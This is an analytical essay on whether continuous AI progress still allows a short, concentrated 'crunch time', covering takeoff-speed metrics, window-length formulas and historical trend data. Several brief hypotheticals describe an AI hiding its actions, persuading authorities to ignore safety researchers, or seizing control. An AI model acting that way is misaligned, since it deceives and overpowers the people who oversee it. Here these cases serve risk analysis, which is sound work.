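# Whether AI development will have a distinct crunch time if progress is continuous

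## What "crunch time" means and what is in dispute

In writing on AI risk, "crunch time" means a period with an unusually high concentration of important decisions about advanced AI that people can still influence. Many people who work on AI risk expect such a period shortly before very powerful AI arrives, and some plan their research and careers around it. They think most of the danger, and most of the chances to reduce it, will fall within a few months or years. Others expect AI to keep improving smoothly, and conclude that the important decisions will be spread over many years, with no period that stands out.

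Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, describes in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* a "crucial period" in which the most extreme risks emerge and when he thinks going slowly matters most. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that if AI systems come to do AI research from end to end, the world will "cross a Rubicon" into a future almost impossible to forecast. This describes a threshold rather than a period like crunch time, and it leaves open how long anyone would have to act before or after crossing it.

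By contrast, some people who take the danger seriously expect conditions to grow steadily more crunch-like as progress speeds up, without a sharp threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works on risk assessment at the AI evaluation group METR, says many people who want AI to move faster expect even slower change. In her description, they think the technology, left alone, would take fifty or a hundred years to spread through the economy. She made these remarks in an interview rebroadcast by The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* in spring 2026.

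### A few terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do, but authors differ widely on how capable a system must be to qualify. Cotra describes a panel in New York where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do. About seven of the ten panellists expected it by 2030, yet eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following decade. When Cotra asked how both could be true, some of them switched to a much weaker definition, under which AGI more or less existed already.

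Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, or to a world that AI has transformed, and takeoff speed is the calendar time this transition takes. An estimate of takeoff speed needs a defined start and end. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander measures from when AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than four years and 75% that it takes less than ten. Half of his probability therefore lies between one year and ten, a range that includes both a rushed transition and one lasting about two parliamentary terms.

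Leverage is how much a given effort at a given time changes the final outcome. People who expect a crunch time usually expect leverage to be high during it.

### Definitions in use

In the oldest and loosest usage, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, called the present crunch time for the whole human species. He compared it to the hour before a final exam, with the "hour" being roughly this century. In 2021 Eli Tyre used "final crunch time" for a much narrower period, the last stretch of a few months to a few years. Tyre was following up a claim that people will do most of the work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend) in the last few years before the deadline. If so, the best use of 2021 was to equip whoever would be doing that work. Readers dropped the word "final", so "crunch time" came to refer to both a period of decades and a period of months.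 Tyre later regretted the choice and thought of renaming the shorter period the "AI endgame".

A 2022 proposal defines crunch time, without reference to dates, as the period when working for direct effects becomes relatively more important than improving one's position. The idea of improving one's position comes from the essay *P₂B*, whose title stands for "Plan to P₂B Better". *P₂B* argues that most good plans begin with steps that make later planning better, such as learning, saving money, recruiting allies and gathering data. Someone who only ever took such steps would achieve nothing, so at some point acting on the goal itself has to take priority, and crunch time is the period after that point. The 2022 proposal was meant to replace an older notion, the point of no return, which Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* defines as the day when people trying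 to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much.

Zach Stein-Perlman has mostly used "crunch time" to mean a period shortly before critical systems when alignment research becomes much more productive. *Slowing AI* lists reasons to expect this. Researchers will have stronger models to help them and will know better what the dangerous systems look like. Companies will be able to pay the extra cost of making the critical model safe, because the model will exist. Other changes will work against this. The field will be more crowded, with more people and governments trying to influence the same decisions, and the world may be changing faster. Stein-Perlman concludes that leverage is roughly higher near the end, but that the difference depends on the goal and is hard to determine even for a particular goal. Much of the difference also depends on whether the people involved realise that the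 end is near.

Someone can reject the premise about research and still think the danger is close. Delegating the hard parts of alignment to an AI that may be incompetent or hostile takes expertise that the person delegating may lack, and if they do, stronger models help little. Anyone who believes this and also thinks the next generation of systems will be catastrophic expects disaster without any crunch time in Stein-Perlman's sense.

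The most recent usage is Cotra's. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, she tied crunch time to the point when AI is rapidly accelerating AI research and development. She hopes society will then redirect much of the AI labour from making AI stronger to protective work, such as alignment research and defence against pandemics. For that to work, she says, people must be able to see crunch time coming, and it must last at least six months or a year without drastic measures to slow AI development. Wiblin summarises her estimate of its length as perhaps a year or less, which leaves the plan very little margin.

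The plan needs the six months to succeed, but a crunch time in Cotra's sense might not provide them. She also describes a case in which AIs are excellent at AI research but poor at everything else, including safety research. Everyone would know that it was crunch time and that six months remained, but nobody could use the AIs for protection. Under Stein-Perlman's definition, this would not be crunch time.

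### Decisions spread over time

A January 2023 essay, *What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, describes crunch time in terms general enough to cover most of these usages. It starts from the set of all decisions that affect how advanced AI turns out. A commenter suggested that these might include releasing ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, choosing the reward that a system learns from, passing a law, publishing a model's weights or keeping them secret, and shutting down a system that behaves badly.

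Decisions differ in importance, meaning how much the outcome would change if the choice went the other way. They also differ in how easily people can influence them. Nobody can influence a past decision. Influence over a future decision depends partly on a person's position, since an adviser to the US president can affect a presidential order much more easily than a graduate student can. It also depends on foresight, because it is hard to influence a decision that one did not see coming.

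The essay conveys the rest in hand-drawn graphs, but a small formula makes it exact. Let decision *i* fall at time *tᵢ*, with importance *mᵢ* and ease of influence *eᵢ*. A momentous decision that nobody can touch is of no practical interest, and neither is a trivial one that anybody can sway, so a natural weight for each decision is the product of the two. Adding up the weights in a stretch of length Δ and dividing by Δ gives a density:

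$$D(t) = \frac{1}{\Delta}\sum_{t \le t_i < t+\Delta} m_i\, e_i$$

Crunch time is a period in which *D* is far higher than at other times. Suppose the decisions made over ten years have a total weight of 100. If that weight is spread evenly, the density is 10 a year. If 60 falls in a single year, that year has a density of 60 and the other nine average about 4.4.

Nobody has said how far *D* must rise above its level at other times for a period to count as crunch time. The answer also depends on Δ, because a single decisive afternoon would raise *D* sharply if Δ is a day but only slightly if Δ is a decade. *D* also measures when decisions are made, which can be well after the work that influences them. A treaty draft written in year two may settle a choice made in year eight, so a high *D* in year eight doesn't prove that year eight is the best time to work.

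The distribution can take many shapes, and only some of them contain a crunch time:

- **One peak.** Density climbs, stays high for a while and falls. This is what most people have in mind. The fall may be a cliff, if an AI or a small group takes control and no influenceable decisions remain.
- **Several peaks.** Important decisions come in bursts, perhaps around a new kind of model, an international crisis and a change of government, with quieter years in between. There would then be several crunch times, and preparing for "the" crunch would be a mistake.
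- **A plateau.** Density stays about level for decades. Every year matters, and no year matters much more than the next.
- **A slow decline.** People lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over more roles, so each year's decisions count for a little less than the last year's.
- **A peak already past.** The decisions that mattered most are behind us, and what remains is the working out of their consequences.

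The shape may also differ from person to person. An official in Washington may have a busy stretch while a law is being drafted, and an engineer at an AI company may have a different one when the company trains a particular model. The essay suggests that the term "crunch time" may still be useful if people apply it to one field at a time. The chart also doesn't show how capable AI is. Continuous progress means that AI capability improves in line with its past trend, and this does not by itself determine which of these shapes will occur.

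### Concentrated, short, recognisable

People who say there will be a crunch time usually mean that the important decisions will be concentrated in one period, that this period will be short, and that someone will be able to tell when it has begun. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

A critical period can be concentrated without being brief. If half the weight in a fifty-year span falls in one run of five years, those years have nine times as much weight per year as the rest, but they still last longer than a US presidential term. A period can also be brief without being recognized, since the decisive months could pass inside one company that keeps the evidence in its own records. Or governments and the public could agree that a critical period has begun, and it could then last for years.

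A fast takeoff is also different from crunch time. AI could go from human level to far beyond it in months, but few decisions made in those months might matter if earlier choices about chips, laws and company structure had already fixed the result.

Evidence therefore needs to be sorted by whether it bears on length, concentration or recognition. A finding that automated research would take five years to produce superintelligence bears on length but hardly on concentration. A good early-warning system helps with recognition but leaves the distribution of decisions mostly unchanged. People who argue that smooth progress rules out crunch time need to say which of the three it rules out. Their argument is often about surprise, which is part of recognition.

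### Two awkward cases

*What's going on with 'crunch time'?* describes two cases that test the definitions. In one, crunch time lasts a day and a single person decides, such as the head of a company choosing whether to release a system that nobody could later recall. In the other, it lasts five years, and thousands of people in companies, ministries and courts make thousands of decisions.

| Crunch time as... | One day, one decider | Five years, thousands of deciders |
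|---|---|---|
| this century | Falls inside it | Falls inside it |
| the last few months to few years | Too short to fit | At or beyond the upper end |
| a peak in influenceable decisions | Yes, for anyone who can reach the decider | Yes, if the years on either side are much thinner |
| the time when direct work beats preparation | Only for the decider and a few advisers | Begins at different times for different people |
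| the time when safety research is far more productive | No, a day is too short for research | Yes, if the systems really help |
| the time when AI rapidly speeds up AI research | Possibly, but far too short for Cotra's plan | Yes, if the speed-up lasts, with ample time for the plan |

The century-long sense of "crunch time" covers both cases, so it gives no information about either. The sense based on direct work gives the oddest results. In the one-day case, nearly everyone's useful contribution comes earlier, as preparation, such as earning the decider's trust or writing a good plan in advance, so most people never reach a point where they should switch to direct work. In the five-year case, a two-month course is still worth the time in year one but probably not in the last weeks of year five, so each person switches on a different date.

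Only the definition of crunch time as a peak in influenceable decisions fits both cases easily, which is a good reason to prefer it as the basic meaning. But the phrase then conveys little on its own, because it covers both the lone executive and the five years of legislation. These call for such different preparations that the essay raises the possibility that people might do better to think about them separately.

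### What people want the word for

Although "crunch time" is imprecise, people keep using the phrase, mostly because they want a signal to change what they are doing. Cotra advises favouring very short-term work once crunch time starts and finishing slow work beforehand, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which AI may be unable to speed up. The phrase is also useful as shorthand, because someone who says that crunch time has begun may be summarising fifteen developments, believed with varying confidence, and using them to forecast fifty more.

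Some people who have no reason to work on AI safety today might drop everything to do so once the decisive period starts, but they would need to coordinate so that they moved at roughly the same time. That requires an agreed trigger and someone whose announcement the others would trust. Without those, people could spend much of the period arguing about whether it had begun. In spring 2026 the host of The Cognitive Revolution told listeners that crunch time was "arguably here now" and urged them to get involved. In Tyre's sense of the phrase, this meant that at most a few years were left, but in Yudkowsky's sense it told listeners nothing new.

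A signal is also useful only if crunch time lasts longer than people take to respond to it. A researcher can change projects in a few weeks, but a legislature that starts drafting a law when the signal comes may need years.

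## What continuous progress means, and why it does not fix the length of the window

How long a crunch time lasts depends on how quickly AI moves through the levels of ability at which the important decisions come up. Smooth progress through those levels could take many years, as people who expect it often assume, but it could also be fast, because a curve without jumps can still be very steep.

### Trends and jumps

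Continuous progress follows the past trend, so no single project suddenly builds a system far more capable than anything before it. A discontinuity is a break from that trend. Researchers usually measure its size by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate, a method set out in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. By this measure, chess programs jumped ahead by a bit over five years in 2007.

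Progress can be continuous by this definition and still be fast. One example is generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to make images that another can't tell from real ones. In 2014 they produced crude black-and-white faces, and by late 2018 the faces looked nearly like photographs. Each paper improved a little on the last and used more computing power, and no project got far ahead of the others.

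Continuous progress can also leave one country or company far ahead, because a lead can build up through small improvements. Rifles got slightly better each decade, yet nations that could manufacture them had a great advantage over nations that couldn't. This example counts against a suggestion by the research group AI Impacts that a decisive strategic advantage (enough of a lead to impose one's will on everyone else) arguably requires a large discontinuity.

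Continuity also doesn't rule out AI that improves AI. If AI systems become excellent at AI research through a series of small improvements, their contribution to the research grows gradually. AI Impacts accepts that such a feedback loop isn't strictly a discontinuity, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, but it could look much like one to the people living through it.

Continuous progress does mean that a slightly weaker system comes before any dangerous one. People can test the weaker system, watch it fail and fix the problem before the next one arrives. Without it, they would have to get everything right the first time. How much the weaker system helps depends on how much earlier it arrives. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky grants that before an AI can hide its actions completely, there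 will be one that can hide 95% of their meaning. But he adds that the earlier AI may come "only 2 hours earlier".

### World output as a test

Checking whether progress is in line with the past requires a measure. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) uses world economic output. It counts takeoff as slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and so comes first, and that a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy.

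Output now grows about 3% a year, and it would have to grow about 19% a year to double in four years. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the growth rate doubles every year. Over the next four years growth would be 6, 12, 24 and 48%, and output would slightly more than double. Two years later the economy would be growing by 192% a year. This counts as a slow takeoff because output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, although only six years separate an ordinary economy from one that nearly triples in a year. If the growth rate quadrupled each year instead, to 12, 48 and then 192%, the takeoff would take three years and would count as fast, because no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling.

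Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* turns the test into a ratio between successive doubling times. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson treats ratios of 4 or more as fast and ratios of 2 or less as slow. By his count, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of 2 to 3, and the five since then had ratios below 2. There may be one precedent for a ratio above 4, which AI Impacts places between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of farming. Davidson also considers measuring how long annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He notes that durations are easier to understand than ratios, but that their start and end points are fairly arbitrary.

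Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, objected in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that output is the wrong thing to watch. The AI abilities that bring about the point of no return may not be the ones that make the economy grow. To speed up the world economy, companies have to design new products, build factories and run AI cheaply enough to replace workers in many jobs. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to control a political faction from behind the scenes. A hostile AI might need to do even less, such as persuade the authorities to keep ignoring a small group of safety researchers. Rival states might also keep their best AI off the market, as in a cold war.

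Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Someone watching only output would have noticed the change about 150 years late. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, but Matthew Barnett, commenting on the essay, offered more ordinary evidence that output lags behind technology. Inventions such as the steam engine and the computer may slow growth at first, because firms have to pay to reorganise around them.

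According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected output to accelerate before the point of no return, because he thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could then deploy a system widely, and speed up the economy with it, in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. This holds only if companies can deploy each system faster than developers improve on it. Davidson, who uses output as one of his measures, concedes that economic signs may appear long after dangerous abilities do. Yudkowsky goes further and expects world output to stay on trend until AI ends the world abruptly. He argues that regulation and institutional habit will keep weaker AI from transforming the economy, and that only an AI strong enough to get around those barriers will break the trend.

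In place of output, Kokotajlo proposes to call a takeoff slower the more of these conditions hold in the period before the point of no return:

- smaller failures occur that people can learn from;
- the leading AI systems differ from one another;
- many more people worry about the risk;
- several projects are at the frontier;
- the world is already changing fast and in unexpected ways.

Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which his definition and Christiano's give opposite answers. In one, weaker AI is hugely profitable and everybody is alarmed, but new technology takes several years to spread through the economy, and the point of no return comes before growth picks up. Kokotajlo's conditions hold, so he counts this as slow, but it fails Christiano's test. In the other, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour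 of thought. It soon neutralises its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This passes Christiano's test, although the danger arrived with little warning.

Kokotajlo's conditions are a good list of what people hope to gain from a slow takeoff. But if they are used as the definition, "a slow takeoff will give us warning" becomes true by definition, when it is one of the main things in dispute. They also don't include any length of time, so two worlds could meet all five conditions equally well and differ by years in how long anyone had to act.

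### Years of technology per year

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a 2026 essay on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures the speed of takeoff by progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace of human progress over the past 20 years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields. The speed of takeoff is the number of years of progress, at the baseline pace, that each calendar year would then bring.

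On the classic "fast" view, AI systems improve their own software until, within months, they far surpass people. Physical technology barely advances during that time, but then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months, weeks or days. On the view usually called "slow", AI must also automate the physical work behind AI, such as making chips, before the feedback loop can start. Physical technology therefore speeds up earlier and more gradually, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years of automated science. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will make research somewhat faster or merely prevent it from slowing down.

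This yardstick bears more directly than output on who could overpower whom. If one country is six months ahead in AI, its lead in weapons technology is half a year at the old pace, but a century at 200 years of progress per calendar year. In the interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, Cotra says there is a good chance that the world will see something like 10,000 years of progress by 2050 rather than 25, an average of 400 years of progress per calendar year.

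The weak point is the step from automated thinking to physical inventions. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) disputes the common claim that nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft would follow within a few years of automating AI research, and calls for more thought about what such projects would take to build. If factories and experiments hold inventions back, physical technology could advance slowly even while AI improved quickly. Davidson calls these two speeds impact takeoff and capabilities takeoff, and either can be faster. Regulation might keep capable AI out of the economy for decades, or it might hold AI's impact near zero until a misaligned system took control by force, when nearly all the impact would come at once.

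### Smooth and slow are different things

The textbook chapter *Takeoff* treats speed and continuity as separate properties and sketches a curve for each of the four combinations. Past technologies supply an example of each:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Smooth** | Rifles became slightly more accurate each decade. | Computer-generated faces went from crude to nearly photographic between 2014 and 2018, in small steps. |
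| **With jumps** | Chess programs improved over decades, with a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. | The first atomic bombs, in 1945, were thousands of times more powerful than earlier bombs, and came within a few years of the project's start. |

Progress can be both smooth and fast, so showing that jumps are unlikely does not show that there will be plenty of time. Arguments about crunch time often overlook this case and consider only smooth, slow progress and fast progress with jumps, but several detailed forecasts describe progress of this kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away. Davidson used a model without sudden jumps to predict that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted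 by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

The term "slow takeoff" makes the confusion worse. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano's "slow" takeoff could easily last only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* (2024), Raemon reports having long taken "slow" to mean "longer in calendar time", and expects policymakers to make the same mistake. Raemon recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or "soft" and "hard".

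Raemon also argues that a smooth takeoff may well be quicker than a sharp one. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and this help adds up over the whole period, whereas in a sharp takeoff AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. Davidson similarly argues that, for a fixed amount of computing needed to train AGI, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for AGI, because earlier systems do less to speed up development.

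Christiano wrote that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to arrive later, and so expect AI's large impact to be further from today. Cotra likewise notes that anyone who expects a slower takeoff will probably also expect a longer wait for fully automated science. Both points can be right, because smoother progress tends to bring AGI sooner for a given difficulty of building it, but people who expect smooth progress often also think AGI is harder to build. A forecaster who expects a "slow takeoff" could therefore expect AGI in three years or in thirty.

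### Smooth by what measure?

The same history can be smooth by one measure and jumpy by another. Even with a single measure, whether progress looks continuous can depend on how one draws the trend. AI Impacts' *Continuity of progress* gives the example of land speed records. No jump exceeds ten years of progress when one straight line is drawn through all the records, but splitting them into several successive straight trends gives jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. AI Impacts acknowledges that it uses judgment to decide how to extend a trend.

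Progress can look continuous on one measure and discontinuous on another. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, contained little new technology compared with earlier AI, yet broke the trend in Go-playing ability. Even that break may have been smaller than it seemed at the time. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year off.

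Some measures jump for trivial reasons. When a new brand of scooter enters production, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one, which is an infinitely large jump when measured in years of past progress. AI Impacts excludes such cases from its count and argues that they rarely matter, because an important new product would also show up as a jump in some broader measure that people already cared about, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

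*Continuity* also has a mathematical meaning, which fits this debate poorly. *Continuous takeoff is a bad name* points out that an S-shaped curve is continuous, yet very hard to extend for someone who has only seen the part before the bend. A staircase jumps at every step, yet anyone who has seen a few steps can predict the rest. The essay argues that people really disagree about whether future progress will resemble past progress, and it suggests "historical" and "ahistorical" as better terms. The suggestion has merit because a trend must be predictable to be useful for planning. But the window can still be very short even if forecasters correctly predict it.

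Cotra says in a footnote that, in her fast scenario, a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. Her graph of physical technology, covering the same events, stays low and then shoots up. People inside an AI company might therefore describe these years as smooth, and people outside as a shock.

### The length of the window

The length of the window, unlike its smoothness, doesn't depend on the choice of measure. Let *c* be AI capability on any scale, and suppose that the important decisions come up while *c* is within a range of width *W*. Let *v* be the speed of progress, in units of capability per year. If the speed is constant, the window lasts

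$$T = \frac{W}{v}$$

If the speed changes along the way, each small step *dc* takes a time *dc/v(c)*, and the window is the sum of these times over the whole range:

$$T = \int_{c_0}^{c_0+W} \frac{dc}{v(c)}$$

Using a different scale changes both the width and the speeds, but the two changes cancel, so *T* stays the same as long as the window opens and closes at the same events. Davidson uses the constant-speed version for one of his estimates. He measures capability by effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In his example, AGI takes a million times as much effective compute as some weaker AI, a gap of six orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Spending on training grows at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and computation per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each grow at a continuous rate of 40%. Together these add about half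 an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap takes about 13 years.

That answer depends on its inputs, and Davidson calls one of them, the size of the gap, very important and very uncertain. When he wrote, his central guess for the training needs of AGI was twelve orders of magnitude above the largest training run so far, which would make twelve the largest possible gap. At half an order of magnitude a year, continuous progress would take about 24 years to cross a gap of twelve and about four years to cross a gap of two.

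A discontinuity shortens the window by skipping part of the range. At a constant speed, a jump worth two years of ordinary progress shortens the window by two years, provided the whole jump falls inside the range. A jump before AI reaches the range makes the window start earlier without shortening it. Even if there are no jumps, the window could still be short because the range is narrow or because progress through it is fast.

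Leverage follows from the same quantities. Let *ℓ(c)* be the leverage available per unit of capability, meaning how much people can still influence the outcome through the decisions that come up as AI passes that level. The leverage available per month is this amount multiplied by the speed in units of capability per month:

$$\text{leverage per month} = \ell(c)\, v(c)$$

When progress speeds up, people have to make the same decisions in fewer months. This can produce a peak like the ones in the earlier definition of crunch time, even if no level of capability matters more than any other.

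**An illustration.** The figures here are invented to show how the calculation works, and they aren't a forecast. Suppose the dangerous range is three orders of magnitude wide, with leverage spread evenly across it. If AI gains one order of magnitude a year throughout, the window lasts three years and each month holds about 2.8% of the leverage. Now suppose that AI enters the range at the same speed, but its speed doubles with each order of magnitude gained, rising gradually all the way:

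| Order of magnitude | Speed (orders per year) | Time taken | Leverage per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, rising to 2 | 8.7 months | 3.8% |
| Second | 2, rising to 4 | 4.3 months | 7.7% |
| Third | 4, rising to 8 | 2.2 months | 15.4% |

The window now lasts about 15 months instead of 36, so smooth acceleration has removed about 21 months, nearly as much as a sudden jump worth two years. Half the leverage falls in the last 4 months, with under 3% in the first month and about 18% in the final one. Progress never jumps, and someone who had seen speed follow the same rule before AI reached the range could have predicted the whole course.

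The acceleration also gives people less time to study a slightly weaker system before each new one arrives. When AI enters the range, a system a tenth of an order of magnitude weaker than the newest one is about 38 days old. By the end of the range, such a system is less than 5 days old, which leaves almost no time to study it. The leader also gets further ahead of other developers. A developer six months behind would be half an order of magnitude behind at constant speed, but on the accelerating path it is nearly two orders of magnitude behind when the leader reaches the end of the range.

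The rule can't hold forever, because the curve would reach infinity about two months after the end of the range. Progress would have to slow down at some point, but this would lengthen the window only if it happened within the range. If speed halved with each order of magnitude, the same range would take about ten years to cross, and half the leverage would fall in the first 2.6 years. The peak comes at the end of the window if progress accelerates and at the beginning if it slows down. Which is more likely depends largely on how much AI speeds up AI research. Leverage also doesn't have to be even across the range, since a small gain in capability could change the danger a lot.

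### Decisions that follow the calendar

The calculation assumes that decisions come up when AI reaches particular levels of capability. This is roughly right for many decisions inside AI companies. A company has to decide whether to release a model once it has built it, and whether to let AI run its research once the AI is good enough. If progress doubles in speed, these decisions come up twice as often.

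Laws, budgets and elections mostly don't work like this. The United States holds national elections every two years, however fast AI is improving. A three-year window always contains at least one of them and sometimes two. A 15-month window that opens at a random moment has about a three in eight chance of containing none. Careers also take years to build. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* notes that supporting candidates for state office or junior national office is worth more if advanced AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the candidates can go on to more influential offices. Forethought also rates building a community of AI safety researchers in China more highly on longer timelines, because it will probably take a long time.

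Decisions that follow the calendar add a second term to the formula, *k(t)*, for leverage that arrives at its own pace:

$$\text{leverage per month} = \ell(c)\, v(c) + k(t)$$

In the invented example, suppose that half the leverage over the three-year window had come from decisions tied to capability and half from decisions spread evenly over the calendar. On the accelerating path, the last 4 months would then hold about 43% of the leverage in the window instead of half, so the peak would be only a little lower. The larger effect is that nearly 60% of the calendar decisions would come too late, because the window closes after 15 months instead of three years.

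Some calendar processes can be sped up, as when legislatures pass emergency laws, and then part of *k(t)* moves with events. Court cases and treaty negotiations are harder to rush, so anyone relying on them has to start before the window opens, when acting is more difficult to justify.

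## How smooth AI progress has been up to late 2026

Both the history of other technologies and AI's own record are evidence about whether AI will keep improving without jumps. Other technologies show roughly how often jumps happen. AI's record is shorter, but it now includes several episodes that looked like jumps at the time.

### Jumps in other technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes AI Impacts' search for jumps in 38 technological trends. The group had offered a bounty for examples of abrupt progress, so the sample leans heavily towards technologies where someone suspected a jump. The researchers extended each earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential, and counted a new record as a discontinuity if it came at least ten years earlier than the trend predicted. Grace called a jump "robust" if it lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the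 trend, and "large" if it equalled more than a century of progress on the earlier trend.

Ten events were large and robust, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missiles. Five more were robust but worth only ten to a hundred years of progress. Another 48 passed the ten-year mark, but in trends too noisy or patchy to be meaningful. At least one large robust jump occurred in 32% of the trends. Grace treats this figure as an upper bound for technology in general because of how the group found its cases. Even in this sample, such jumps came only about once per thousand years of trend.

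Trends in single product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for trends in other measures. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds. Nuclear weapons were powerful, but it isn't clear that they made explosions cheaper.

Several of the large jumps happened when gradual progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster from 1903 onwards, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic non-stop until 1919. The first to do so was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of gradual improvement in speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once. Anyone following aeroplanes rather than ocean crossings could have predicted the jump.

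This history suggests general AI ability should jump less often than any one skill, because it is a broad measure. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps, though two trends are a very small sample.

### Two measures of general ability

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then have an AI attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve for the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

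$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that *h* measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an AI can work alone. AIs typically finish these tasks several times faster than people do.

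In January 2026 METR estimated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record (about 3.6 times longer each year), but every 130.8 days since 2023 (about 7 times longer each year). Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonable arguments for expecting much faster progress in 2025, because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. By August 2025 he judged that progress had sped up somewhat, without any very large jumps.

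Estimates of the growth rate are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But a steady doubling time doesn't guarantee steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

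The other main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together from the scores, so that it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

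The index rises in steps over short periods. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and nearly a year later the best model was only 0.3 points higher. Over longer periods the steps average out. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and none of them is much more than two points from it. The line predicted a score of about 168 for a record-setting model in mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* page, the best score by late 2026 was 173, near the top of that range and about four months ahead of the line.

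### A bend with a small jump in it

A jump, or discontinuity, puts AI ahead of its trend in one step, while a bend changes how fast it progresses afterwards. The two often occur together. In AI Impacts' study, 15 of the 38 trends changed speed sharply, and in 14 of those a change of speed coincided with a discontinuity.

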